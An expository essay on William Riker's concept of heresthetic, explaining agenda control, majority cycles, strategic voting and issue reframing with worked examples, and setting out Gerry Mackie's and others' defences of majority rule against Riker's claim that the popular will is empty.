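# Heresthetic and Framing: How Redefining a Choice Changes What a Majority Decides

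## What heresthetic is, and how a new issue can break a majority

Heresthetic is the art of winning a group decision by changing the choice people face without changing their preferences. The American political scientist William H. Riker (1920–1993) coined the word from a Greek root for choosing. He wanted a name for moves that "rhetoric" did not cover, such as adding an option, changing the order of the votes, or raising an issue that splits the other side's supporters. Riker taught at the University of Rochester and pioneered the use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, in the study of politics. *William Harrison Riker* (2001), a memoir by his students Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, traces the word to Riker's *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984), though Riker there refers back to a piece he wrote in 1983.

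People who expect to lose have more reason to change the question than people who are winning. For that reason, Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, attributes much of the rhythm of political life to politicians out of power. The same logic applies in small bodies, and Epstein and Shvetsova (2002), in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the US Supreme Court*, look for such maneuvering among judges. Körösényi, in *Stuck in Escher’s staircase*, sorts Riker's cases into five forms: adding an alternative, putting a new issue on the agenda, manipulating the voting procedure, voting tactically against one's real preference, and changing the dimension on which people judge.

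### Heresthetic, rhetoric, priming and framing

Seven friends are deciding where to eat. Four want pizza and three want noodles, so pizza will win a show of hands. If a noodle lover convinces one of the four that the pizzeria has gotten worse, noodles win 4 to 3. This is rhetoric, or persuasion, which tries to change what people prefer or believe.

Or she could use heresthetic, pointing out that the town has two pizzerias and calling a single vote among all three places. The pizza lovers split two and two, and noodles win with three votes, though nobody's preferences have changed.

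She might also grumble, just before the vote, about what last month's dinner cost. Everyone already knew the prices, but price now matters more to their choice. Psychologists call this priming, which happens when people give an issue more weight because something has brought it to mind. Framing changes how a choice is presented. "Nine in ten customers go home happy" and "one in ten goes home unhappy" describe the same noodle bar, but listeners may like it more when they hear the first version. Researchers call different wordings of the same facts equivalence frames, and have run many experiments on them. An emphasis frame is looser and stresses one consideration over others, as when she presents the evening as a chance to try something new and doesn't mention the bill.

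Heresthetic is not cleanly separate from rhetoric or framing. In 1984 Riker wrote that rhetoric converts people by argument, while heresthetic means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly". But in a 1996 passage that Körösényi quotes, even people who do not wish to help the strategist "are compelled by the structure of the situation" to do so. Later users of the term lean towards framing. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (*Policy & Politics*, 2018) describes a "dimension" heresthetic, in which policy-makers reframe an unpopular policy to tap attitudes that people already hold. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, writing on mergers of local councils, likewise treat heresthetic as drawing on the audience's latent attitudes.

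Körösényi argues that if a politician can make one concern seem very important and another seem not to matter, it is odd to claim that voters' preferences have stayed fixed. His critics reply that only the context of the decision has changed. The dispute is partly about what "preference" means, and a simple model helps to distinguish the meanings.

### Issues as distances

In the spatial model of voting, each issue is a scale, or issue dimension. Economic policy, for instance, might run from 0 (low tariffs) to 1 (high tariffs). A voter's favourite position on all the issues taken together is that voter's ideal point, and an option costs the voter more the further it lies from there. With two issues, the simplest formula is:

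cost = w1 × (distance on issue 1) + w2 × (distance on issue 2)

The voter picks the option with the lowest cost. The weights w1 and w2 express salience, which is how much each issue dimension matters to a person comparing options. A voter with w2 = 0 may well have a view on issue 2, but that view doesn't affect the choice.

In these terms, rhetoric moves ideal points, or beliefs about where the options lie, and priming changes the weights on issues. Heresthetic changes the list of options, the order of voting and the set of issues in play, and raising a dormant issue amounts to raising its weight above zero. Riker (1990), in *Heresthetic and Rhetoric in the Spatial Model*, observes that in the field's main theorems the motions vary and the voters do not. So "preferences as they are" can safely mean fixed ideal points, but not always a fixed ranking of the options. Körösényi is right about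 rankings and Riker's defenders are right about ideal points, because a change in the weights can reverse a ranking while every ideal point stays where it was.

One of Riker's favourite cases, which Körösényi retells, shows a change of weights. The US government wanted to ship nerve gas from Okinawa through Washington State, and everyone expected the Senate to approve. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington, argued that the President had made an agreement with Japan without asking for the Senate's consent. He could have complained about the danger to his constituents, but that argument seldom moves senators from other states. Senators who cared little about the risk to another state already cared a good deal about the Senate's powers, and they passed his amendment.

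### Condorcet winners, cycles and agenda control

On a single issue, a majority is hard to break. If voters are lined up along a scale by the positions they prefer, the median voter is the one in the middle. Any option to the left of the median voter's ideal point loses to that point, because the median voter and everyone further right prefer the median position, and together they make up more than half. The same holds for options to the right. The median position is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948.

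Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three councillors can fund one project:

- Ines prefers the park to the library and the library to the road.
- Tom prefers the library to the road and the road to the park.
- Ruth prefers the road to the park and the park to the library.

The park beats the library with the votes of Ines and Ruth. The library beats the road with the votes of Ines and Tom. The road beats the park with the votes of Tom and Ruth. This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each councillor ranks the options consistently.

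Agenda control is the power to decide which options come to a vote and in what order. A cycle makes this power valuable. A chair who wants the road puts the park against the library first. The park wins, then loses to the road. The chair can make any of the three projects win this way by holding it back until the end. But Ines, who likes the road least, can stop it by voting for the library in the first round even though she prefers the park, because the library then beats the road. A chair who expects this can put the park last instead. The library would lose to the park in the second round, so the first vote, between the library and the road, is in effect a choice between the park and the road. A majority prefers the road to the park, so the road wins.

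An agenda setter's power in real assemblies depends on how members vote and which type of agenda they use. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, the setter in earlier theory was nearly a dictator over sincere voters but much weaker against strategic ones. That theory assumed one special type of agenda. With the other types that Congress commonly uses, the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters.

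Riker cared about cycles because, when a decision involves two or more issues, there is rarely an option that no majority would abandon for another. He took this result from the political scientist Richard McKelvey, who proved it in the 1970s. Real cycles are harder to identify, since few elections ask voters to rank all the candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, reports one likely case, the Romanian presidential election of 2009. Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana in the run-off with 50.33% of the vote, but polls of head-to-head contests suggested that Basescu would have lost to Crin Antonescu, and Antonescu to Geoana. Mackie (2009), in *Strategic voting and agenda control*, points out that Riker granted that cycles are "quite rare" unless somebody contrives them.

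The main example in the 1984 article shows how a new proposal can revive an old issue. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787 the delegates, voting by state, had to decide how to choose the president. In late July they preferred election by the national legislature to election by a body of electors. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured the legislature, moved that its two houses vote in one joint ballot, and his motion passed, seven states to four. But a joint ballot would have favoured the large states, so it reopened the quarrel between large and small states that had dominated the Convention in July. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature, took the opportunity to propose electors again, and this time the vote was a tie. The deadlock sent the matter to a committee, which devised the Electoral College. Riker concludes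 that legislative election would probably have survived if Rutledge had not made his motion.

Riker calls the three votes a cycle, in which separate houses beat electors, the joint ballot beat separate houses, and electors tied with the joint ballot. This is a stretch, because a full cycle would require electors to beat the joint ballot, the votes were a month apart, and delegates came and went in between. On 19 July, days before choosing the legislature, the Convention had preferred electors by six states to three. The votes are better evidence that a new issue can upset a majority than that the delegates had stable cyclical preferences.

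### A majority that breaks while nobody moves

In a simple example, 100 voters form three blocs and care about two issues. Bloc N has 35 voters whose ideal point is (0,0), meaning position 0 on both issues. Bloc S has 25 voters at (0,1), and bloc M has 40 at (1,0). Party D takes S's ideal point, (0,1), and party W takes M's, (1,0).

S and M always vote for their own parties, whatever the weights, because they agree with those parties on both issues. N therefore decides the election. N agrees with D on issue 1 and with W on issue 2, so an N voter's loss is w2 from choosing D and w1 from choosing W. While nobody thinks about issue 2, w2 is zero, N votes for D, and D wins 60 to 40. Suppose W finds a way to make issue 2 matter. The result stays the same until w2 exceeds w1, when all of N switches to W and W wins 75 to 25. Just 11 of N's 35 voters would have been enough to give W a majority of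 51.

D can respond by moving to (0,0), N's ideal point. D then wins 60 to 40 again against W alone. But moving away from S leaves room for a third party, T, which enters at (0,1) and takes S's 25 votes.

| Situation | N (35) | S (25) | M (40) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only issue 1 counts (w2 = 0) | D | D | W | D wins 60–40 |
| Issue 2 outweighs issue 1 (w2 > w1) | W | D | W | W wins 75–25 |
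| D moves to (0,0), T enters at (0,1) | D | T | W | W wins with 40, against 35 for D and 25 for T |

In the last row W wins under plurality rule, where the party with the most votes wins. Yet as long as both issues carry some weight, D would beat either rival head to head. It beats W by 60 to 40 because S prefers D to W, and T by 75 to 25 because M prefers D to T. D is therefore the Condorcet winner, so there is no cycle among the three parties, and no ideal point has moved since the start. W's victory depends partly on the voting rule. In a run-off between the top two, T would drop out, S would vote for D, and D would win. Riker interpreted the American presidential election of 1860 in a similar way, with slavery as the issue that split an old majority.

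No rival platform can beat D's new position in a two-way vote. Any rival has to move away from (0,0) on at least one issue. If the weighted move is larger on issue 1, N and S lose more there than they could gain on issue 2, so D gets their 60 votes. If it is larger on issue 2, N and M lose more there than they could gain on issue 1, so D gets their 75 votes. If the two moves are equal, N still votes for D, and neither S nor M can gain by switching to the rival. With exactly two issues, shared weights and costs that add up across issues, a platform that takes the median position on each issue can never be beaten in a two-way vote.

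If voters instead judge each option by its straight-line distance from their ideal point, with both issues counting equally, the protection disappears. S and M now prefer the compromise (0.5, 0.5) to (0,0), by 65 votes to 35. N and S prefer (0, 0.4) to that compromise, by 60 to 40. N and M prefer (0,0) to (0, 0.4), by 75 to 25, which completes a cycle. Whether the same hundred voters, with the same ideal points, have a Condorcet winner or a cycle therefore depends on how they trade one issue off against the other, which few politicians could say about their own electorate.

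If the result of a vote depends on which issues are in play, can it show what the majority wants? Riker imagined an observer called Zeus who knows every voter's true tastes. In a passage that Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, he wrote that even Zeus could not predict the group's choice without also knowing the method of adding those tastes up. In the example, Zeus would also have to know the weights and who might enter the race. Riker concluded that the idea of a popular will discovered by voting is "empty", a word quoted in Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013). His critics answer that the (0,0) platform beat each of its rivals one against one, and that this is a fact about what the majority wanted, whether or not the ballot revealed it.

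## Riker's view: the outcome shows who structured the choice

Riker made his full case that the popular will is "empty" in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He used "populist" for someone who believes that voting reveals what the people want, so that a government carrying out the winning programme does their will, and "liberal" for someone who asks only that elections let voters remove their rulers. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* sets Riker's argument beside a similar view from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who valued democracy as a "sanitary precaution" against abuse of power. Riker held that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a group decision, refutes populism but not liberalism. According to Mackie, one of his chief critics, this reading of voting "approached the status of orthodoxy".

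### Why a result cannot be read as the popular will

The argument starts with the voting rule. Suppose nine club members choose among options A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Run-off between the top two | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Head-to-head votes | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |

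Each rule treats the nine members equally, and none of them has changed their mind. Anyone who calls the result the will of the club has to say which rule reveals it. Riker thought each rule expresses a reasonable idea of fairness and there is no decisive reason to choose one over the others.

Assemblies seldom hold all the head-to-head votes needed to show that an option beats every other, as B does. When the chair steered Ines, Tom and Ruth to the road, they never voted on the library against the road, the one vote that would have exposed the cycle. If Tom had instead liked the road best, the library next and the park least, the road would have beaten both rivals and there would have been no cycle, yet all three councillors would have cast the same votes. The minutes of the two meetings would be identical, so a reader could not tell from them whether the road won because a majority preferred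 it to each rival or because of the agenda.

Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, works through a similar pair of cases. Under the usual parliamentary procedure, members vote on an amendment against the original motion, then on the winner against the status quo. With n options this takes n − 1 votes, but there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an assembly with six options votes on only five of the fifteen pairs.

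A chair who knows about the cycle can do more than pick a favourite from the three projects. Suppose the chair adds a half-sized park at the full price, which every councillor ranks just below the full park. The chair first puts the full park against the road, and the road wins. The library then beats the road, and the half-sized park beats the library with the votes of Ines and Ruth. Everyone has voted sincerely, but the council has chosen a project that all three members rank below the full park, which they rejected in the first round. McKelvey's theorem covers the general case with several issues. If every option loses to some other option, a setter who knows all the voters' preferences can lead sincere voters to any outcome. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report the common summary of such results, "anything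 can happen".

Voters can also manipulate the result by misstating their preferences, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If a voting rule accepts every ranking and always produces one winner from three or more possible ones, then some voter will in some situation gain by voting insincerely, unless the rule makes one person a dictator. For Riker, then, even an individual ballot is uncertain evidence of what the voter prefers.

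An observer who sees only the result cannot rule out that another option would have beaten the winner, that the order of votes decided the matter, or that some voters disguised their views. So Riker took a result as better evidence of who structured the choice than of what the majority wanted.

Riker thought liberalism withstands this criticism because it does not need voting to produce accurate results. He accepted that voters might remove governments erratically, even at random, but the chance of removal still gives rulers a reason to be careful. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he named the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century as the main defence against "populist excesses". He also hoped citizens would learn some social choice theory, but called that "a task for generations".

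### Three devices

The flaws that ruin populism also let politicians influence outcomes through what Riker sorted into three devices: agenda control, strategic voting (including vote trading, in which members support each other's projects) and the manipulation of dimensions. The political scientist Iain McLean remarked that historians had always known about vote trading and agenda manipulation. According to Jack Nagel, quoted by Drew, Endo and Noguchi in *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, Riker preferred manipulating dimensions, usually by adding one.

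The Constitutional Convention of 1787 offers an example of strategic voting. On 17 July the delegates reaffirmed that the national legislature would choose the president, and then struck out the ban on a second term. James McClurg of Virginia moved to replace the seven-year term with tenure during good behaviour, in effect for life. Four states voted for the motion and six against. James Madison believed that only three or four delegates wanted a president for life. Riker calculates that at least ten must have voted yes to carry four delegations, so at least six voted for something they did not want. He thinks they meant to frighten supporters of legislative election with a choice between a president who would scheme for re-election and one who would serve for life.

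### Pliny counts the Senate

The consul Afranius Dexter died violently on 24 June 105, and the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, or former slaves. Nobody knew whether his own people had killed him or, if they had, whether he had ordered them to. Pliny the Younger, a senator and advocate, described the debate in a letter to the jurist Aristo. Riker (1986) retold it as one of the twelve stories in *The art of political manipulation*.

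Pliny proposed releasing the freedmen after an interrogation, another senator proposed banishing them to an island, and a third proposed executing them. The supporters of banishment and death sat together and outnumbered the supporters of release. This old majority agreed only that the freedmen should not go free.

Pliny added no proposal, but he demanded a separate count for each of the existing three. He cited the formula that opened a division, which instructed senators to join those who shared their view. He argued that people who would kill a man do not think like people who would banish him to an island. His opponents could answer that the Senate should first decide between punishment and acquittal and then choose the penalty. Pliny compared this procedure to a contest in which one gladiator sits out the early round and then fights the winner.

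The senator who had proposed death then withdrew his motion and crossed to the side of banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny never states plainly which side won. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, argues that banishment must have won, and illustrates this with shares of 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death. If the supporters of acquittal preferred banishment to death, those shares give the following results.

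| Procedure | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment or acquittal first, then the penalty | Punishment 55–45, then banishment 70–30 | Banishment |
| Three counts, everyone sincere | Acquittal 45, death 30, banishment 25 | Acquittal |
| Three counts, death party crosses over | Banishment 55, acquittal 45 | Banishment |

Two translations of one sentence in the letter disagree. In the one at Roman Letters, more senators favoured acquittal than the other two proposals combined, but then the death party could have gained nothing by switching its votes. In the one quoted in *The Suspicious Death of Consul Afranius Dexter and the Chaotic Trial* (Hansley, 2025), acquittal had more support than either rival alone, which fits the story.

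Pliny used agenda control and his opponent voted strategically, but the case supports Riker less than it first appears to. On Whitton's shares, banishment is the Condorcet winner. Pliny's demand nearly defeated it, and it won because of a strategic vote. Pliny did get the death penalty dropped, but on these figures it would have lost anyway. Nurmi shows that misrepresenting preferences can produce the Condorcet winner in some cases and defeat it in others, so strategic voting alone is weak evidence of whether the majority got its way.

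### Magnuson changes the subject

In the nerve gas case, Magnuson kept the voting procedure the same. The original majority was willing to let the gas cross Washington State to Colorado, and few of those senators had constituents at risk. His amendment added the question of the Senate's right to be consulted, and senators who cared about that right switched sides.

In Körösényi's retelling of Riker, the only evidence that a majority changed sides is that the Senate was expected to approve the shipment, which is weaker evidence than a vote. Some senators may have disliked the shipment already and welcomed a more dignified reason to oppose it. A populist could also object to calling this manipulation. Senators who vote against a shipment because they care more about their constitutional powers are acting on a preference they really hold, even though Magnuson reminded them of it for his own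 purposes.

### Losers in search of an issue

Riker built a theory of political change out of such episodes. Nurmi traces the theory to a difference between losing in politics and losing in a market. A shopper who finds the price too high goes without the goods, but a citizen who loses a vote still has to live under the policy. Losers therefore have a lasting motive to reopen the question. They can look for an alternative that beats the current policy, or for a new dimension that divides its supporters, though Riker admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Many attempts fail. When one succeeds, as Riker thought slavery did in 1860, the losers gain part of the old majority, and the new losers start searching in turn.

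In a passage quoted at the head of *An Intellectual Odyssey*, Riker describes everything people might talk about as a "misty swamp", from which politicians draw the issues that a group considers. His theory predicts that losers will keep searching the swamp for issues, but not which issue will work or when. A long stable period then counts as a series of failed attempts and an upheaval as a successful one, which makes the theory hard to refute. Nurmi raised the question of refutability as soon as the book appeared.

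*The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996), published after Riker's death, deals with how campaigners choose their themes. Riker studied the fight over ratifying the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, in which Federalists supported the document and Antifederalists opposed it. He drew two rules from it:

- **Dominance principle:** when one side dominates the volume of appeals on a theme, the other side abandons that theme.
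- **Dispersion principle:** when neither side dominates, both abandon it.

Time a campaign spends on a theme that wins no votes is time it can't spend on a better one. If Antifederalists are winning the argument about individual rights, Federalists do better to talk about defence than to reply. Each side ends up with its own themes, and both drop any theme on which they are evenly matched, however much it matters. Such a campaign is largely a contest over which question voters will have in mind, so the losing side has reason to look for a new one. The new theme may well be a warning. Riker (1991) used the ratification debates to show how negative appeals can attract marginal voters.

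McLean objected that if both principles held fully, the two sides would talk past each other completely. Measurement is also a problem, since a side can fill the newspapers with a theme that persuades nobody. Drew and colleagues think how far a message penetrates matters more than its volume, and they complain that Riker shifts between "themes", "issues" and "dimensions". They recast the principles as advice. A side that is ahead on one dimension should "fix" it by dismissing new issues as ploys or bringing the decision forward, while a side that is behind should keep looking for another dimension.

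### An art without laws

Riker had once hoped for a science of legislative strategy. In a 1961 article, also quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, he suggested that the subject might have coherent rules, though most writers had treated it as a "mystical art". By the 1980s he was writing of "artistic creativity". In his 1984 article, he wrote that social science should identify the constraints that institutions and culture impose, find the partial equilibria within them, and explain the creative moves by which participants improve their chances. He could offer a detailed history of such moves but no law for predicting which ones succeed.

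Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, reviewed a generation of work that had looked for an equilibrium of tastes and seldom found one. He advised researchers to study institutions instead, which he called "congealed tastes". Institutions can change too, but he expected them to change slowly enough for patterns to show.

Just as importantly, Riker admitted that he could only suspect, "without chance of verification", that Gouverneur Morris had planned the whole sequence around McClurg's motion. A politician who divides the other side by luck leaves the same record as one who planned it.

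Because Riker's work on heresthetic offers few general laws, scholars have asked whether it was the "idiosyncratic" product of one gifted man or the basis of a theory, as Epstein and Shvetsova report. Drew and colleagues answer that Riker set out to explain surprises and thought master herestheticians were rare, so nobody should expect statistical regularity. This answer defends Riker's stories but somewhat weakens his case against populism, because the victories of a few rare masters cannot be what makes ordinary results meaningless.

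### From "could be manipulated" to "is meaningless"

Riker's strongest premises are theorems about what can happen. Nurmi points out that a voting rule counts as manipulable if, under even one arrangement of preferences, a single voter could gain by misrepresenting theirs while everyone else's vote stays fixed. This is weak evidence of real opportunities to manipulate, because the voter may need to know how everyone else ranks the options. Voters need less knowledge under some rules, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. There they need only know their favourite's toughest rival and place it last.

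How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If manipulation decides one vote in fifty and leaves no trace, an observer should still trust any particular result at odds of 49 to 1. If it decides every second vote, a result on its own is close to worthless. Riker argued that every result is suspect because cycles and maneuvers stay hidden. He was right that this gives some reason to doubt every result, but the doubt may be slight, and only evidence about real votes can show how strong it should be.

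The same is true of his point about voting rules. The nine club members produce three winners because of the particular rankings the example gives them. An option that more than half the voters rank first wins on first choices, in a run-off and in every head-to-head vote. Of the rules discussed here, it can lose only under the Borda count. Riker therefore needs evidence that real electorates often have rankings like those of the nine members.

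Riker claimed that manipulation is common. Mackie (2009), in *Assuming irrational actors*, takes Riker's account of the Depew amendment, a voting-rights rider to a proposal for electing senators directly, as an attempt to show that manipulating outcomes by introducing new alternatives is typical of democratic politics. But a dozen stories that Riker picked for their cleverness cannot show how often people on the losing side win this way, because they leave out most of the failed attempts. *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds Mackie's attack powerful against Riker's empirical claims but less convincing against his theory.

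The result of a vote is not the only evidence of what people want. A critique of Riker's last chapter, published on the economics site Econlib, raises the questions of which major issues cycles really affect and whether anyone doubts that the minimum wage is popular. According to the critique, Riker showed almost no interest in opinion research, which might have answered them.

We can draw a more modest conclusion without statistics. One vote alone does not prove that a majority preferred the winner to every alternative, because the council's minutes would be the same whether or not it did. This undermines a president's claim that a single election gave a mandate for each item in a programme, but it does not show that the majority had no preference on those items.

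## The defence of majority rule by Mackie and others

How much Riker's doubts matter depends on how often real votes go wrong in the ways he described. The political scientist Gerry Mackie wrote *Democracy Defended* (2003) largely to answer that question. Before graduate school he had helped to found a forestry workers' cooperative, lobbied for forestry workers and organised election campaigns. In the book's opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, he recalls that the models he studied there "bore no relation to my democratic experiences". According to the publisher's summary, cycles, agenda control, strategic voting and new dimensions are not "sufficiently harmful, frequent, or irremediable" to count against democracy. Other defenders accept more of Riker's account but dispute his conclusions.

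### How often rules disagree

The nine club members elected A, B or C depending on the rule. Mackie uses the same pattern of rankings with 100 voters, and blames the disagreement on rules that ignore most of what voters think. Counting only first choices leaves out the fact that five of the nine rank A last, and the run-off drops B in the first round for having the fewest first choices. Head-to-head votes and the Borda count both use the whole ranking, and both elect B. In the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 11 points and A and C get 8 each. Mackie holds that the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are the same in most practical circumstances.

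Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count can pick different winners. If 51 voters rank A, B, C, 35 rank C, B, A and 14 rank B, C, A, then A wins every head-to-head vote by 51 to 49, but B wins the Borda count by 114 points to A's 102. Choosing between the two rules here means deciding whether a bare majority should defeat a compromise that nobody ranks last.

This dispute goes back to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He proved that no rule can accept any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, decide between two options only by how people rank those two, and still always produce a consistent group ranking of three or more options. The Borda count fails the condition about pairs, since B's victory over A depends on where voters placed C. Mackie sees nothing wrong with that, and attributes the theorem to economists' refusal to compare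 one person's welfare with another's. Iain McLean, in *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), cites what he calls a "never-refuted" argument by Amartya Sen that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid the theorem if those strengths can't be compared between people. So Riker is right that no rule is uniquely correct, but this matters little where the reasonable rules agree.

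How often they agree depends on how similar people's preferences are. Three councillors can rank three projects in 216 combinations, of which 12 produce a cycle, so a cycle would occur one time in 18 if every combination were equally likely. Under the same assumption, the figure for a large electorate is about 9%, and it rises with the number of options. But real opinions are not random, and no cycle can occur among three options if everybody agrees that one of them is not the worst. Keith Dowding, whose *Can Populism Be Defended?* is mostly a defence of Riker, concedes that if people generally order options in similar ways, Arrow's result "may not be so troubling as Riker claims".

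The law professor Saul Levmore doubts that such agreement would survive a determined opponent. In *Public Choice Defended*, he imagines a legislature in which aid to Egypt beats aid to Greece and aid to Turkey. An opponent of the Egyptian plan can propose requiring Egypt to spend the money in the United States, then raising the sum from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, then requiring Egypt to help with a new antiterrorist strategy. Unless the legislators are "inhumanly homogeneous", one of these variants will probably divide the majority. Mackie regards cycles among such close variants as harmless. Levmore answers that $200 million matters to anyone whose own priority goes unfunded. Both have a point, since a cycle between two sums for Egypt does little damage, but a condition that makes the whole bill fail does much more.

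### Rankings that the analyst fills in

To show that a cycle occurred, a historian needs to know how members ranked every option, and a roll call records much less than that. Suppose an assembly of 100 first votes on whether to amend a bill and then on whether to pass it. The amendment succeeds by 55 to 45, and the amended bill fails by 45 to 55. If everyone voted sincerely, the record is consistent with these rankings:

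| Amendment | Amended bill | Members | Rankings that fit, best option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 35 | amended, original, no bill *or* amended, no bill, original |
| For | Against | 20 | no bill, amended, original |
| Against | For | 10 | original, amended, no bill |
| Against | Against | 35 | original, no bill, amended *or* no bill, original, amended |

The assembly never chose between the original bill and no bill. Ten members certainly preferred the original and twenty certainly preferred no bill, but the votes of the other 70 don't show which they preferred. If at least 41 of the 70 preferred the original bill, there was a cycle and the amendment killed a bill that a majority wanted. If fewer than 40 did, having no bill was the Condorcet winner and the amendment made no difference. Historians have to infer the missing rankings from speeches, party ties and earlier votes, and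 a historian who expects a cycle can easily infer rankings that produce it.

Mackie uses this problem to accuse Riker of inconsistency. In a later chapter of *Democracy Defended*, he writes that Riker's case depends at every point on the "obscurity of preferences", the idea that nobody can tell from votes what people want. But Riker had to claim to know what people wanted to show that a cycle or manipulation had occurred. A manipulator, too, needs a good idea of how others rank the options.

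The objection that members' preferences are obscure is strong against Riker's examples, but it also limits Mackie's corrections. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie sets his own "estimates" of members' preferences on the direct election of senators against Riker's inference about the vote, so both men are filling in what the record leaves out. Insiders may also know preferences that historians cannot recover. Dowding cites a flying club where two researchers, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, deliberately steered the choice of aircraft by designing the agenda, and published an account in 1978. Dowding considers this a clear case of manipulation and thinks it worked because the researchers knew things the other members did not. He complains that Mackie sets it aside merely out of distaste. The case shows that manipulation can succeed, but not that it is common.

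### Whether opponents can undo a manipulation

Mackie thinks professional politicians are too shrewd to fall for such tricks very often. When Ines voted for the library to stop the road, she did what he expects of any competent politician. Dowding accepts that strategic voting can undo a manipulated agenda. In his example, five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception, using the Borda count. With beer and five soft drinks on the list, coffee wins by 40 points to beer's 25. The organiser wants alcohol, so he adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school members rank all of these above coffee and the theologians rank them below beer, so beer wins by 61 to 56. If the theologians spot the trick, they can reverse their order of alcoholic drinks. This takes 16 points from beer, and coffee wins by 56 to 45.

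The example is also awkward for Mackie, who recommends the Borda count partly because it takes some account of how strongly people feel. The organiser's longer list did not change how strongly the theologians felt about beer.

The business school can also retaliate. If it reverses its own order of soft drinks, beer wins with 45 points and no soft drink gets more than 40. The theologians could then all put pop first, and pop would win with 56. Each side's best ballot depends on how the other side votes, which it has to guess. Resistance therefore protects legislators who know one another well better than it protects a large electorate that learns of an added option on polling day.

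Dowding also argues that strategic voting may be nearly universal, although he guesses that tactical voting in the usual sense might involve at most 5 to 10% of voters. The person we would most like to see in office is seldom on the ballot, so we choose among those who are. He compares this to buying beer instead of champagne, which shows only what we prefer within our budget. On this reading, Riker is right that an election does not reveal people's preferences over everything possible, but this does not undermine a government that claims only to be the voters' choice among the parties that stood.

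### What the historical cases can prove

According to critics whom Dowding cites, Riker's school surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examines these cases, including those from Congress and the years before the American Civil War, and argues that in each one the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak. McLean, who had written about Riker's work with some sympathy, endorsed this conclusion on the publisher's page for the book, saying that "in almost every case, Riker's story does not hold up". Melvin Hinich (2005), reviewing the book, found Mackie's interpretation "excessively argumentative".

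Levmore accepts for the sake of argument that Mackie is right about every case and that Congress has never had a cycle, but objects that Mackie concludes too much from this. A doctor's claim that obesity causes heart attacks may still be true even if the doctor's own patients turn out to have had some other illness. Levmore also thinks Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Members normally face two options at a time, so no cycle can show up in a single vote. They can't usually bring back a motion that has already lost, even if it would now beat the one that passed. Parties and committees remove other options before any vote. He expects cycles in families, in classrooms choosing an exam format and in presidential primaries, where he doubts that Jimmy Carter in 1976 or Ronald Reagan in 1980 would have beaten every rival one against one.

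Levmore offers these primaries as a hunch, without data, but he is right that a legislative record with no visible cycles would not show that legislators' preferences are free of them. Mackie can defeat Riker's claim that manipulation is everywhere without proving that it is rare. If Riker's examples fail, he has not supported that claim, and manipulation remains possible but of unknown frequency.

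Levmore has a different reason for being relaxed about cycles. Even when the agenda determines the winner, that winner has beaten at least one other option by a majority, and an option that loses to every other option cannot win a series of head-to-head votes. He goes too far in saying that no reasonable democratic system would choose such an option. Among the nine club members, A loses to both B and C by 5 to 4 but still wins if only first choices are counted, which is how many countries elect their legislators.

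### Votes as fallible evidence

Another defence accepts that results are often uncertain. The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, argued that a vote can be good evidence about a right answer without being infallible. Doctors similarly rely on tests that are sometimes wrong, as long as they know roughly how often. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, calls people who argue this way epistemic democrats and says they treat voting as a procedure that approximates "some independent standard of justice".

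The argument has a mathematical basis in a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century thinker after whom the Condorcet winner is named. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. Levmore adds that a group does not need to know whether it is looking for a right answer or adding up preferences, since majority rule suits both.

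Dowding points out that Riker never really attacks this version of populism. In *Liberalism Against Populism*, Riker introduces the popular will as an objectively correct common interest, then switches to a version in which citizens simply vote for what they prefer. His theorems about preferences therefore leave the epistemic defence mostly untouched, but heresthetic threatens it. If a campaigner directs everyone's attention to the same misleading consideration, voters make the same mistakes, and adding more voters no longer makes the majority more likely to be right. If the campaign lowers each voter's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of 101 voters will be wrong about 98% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

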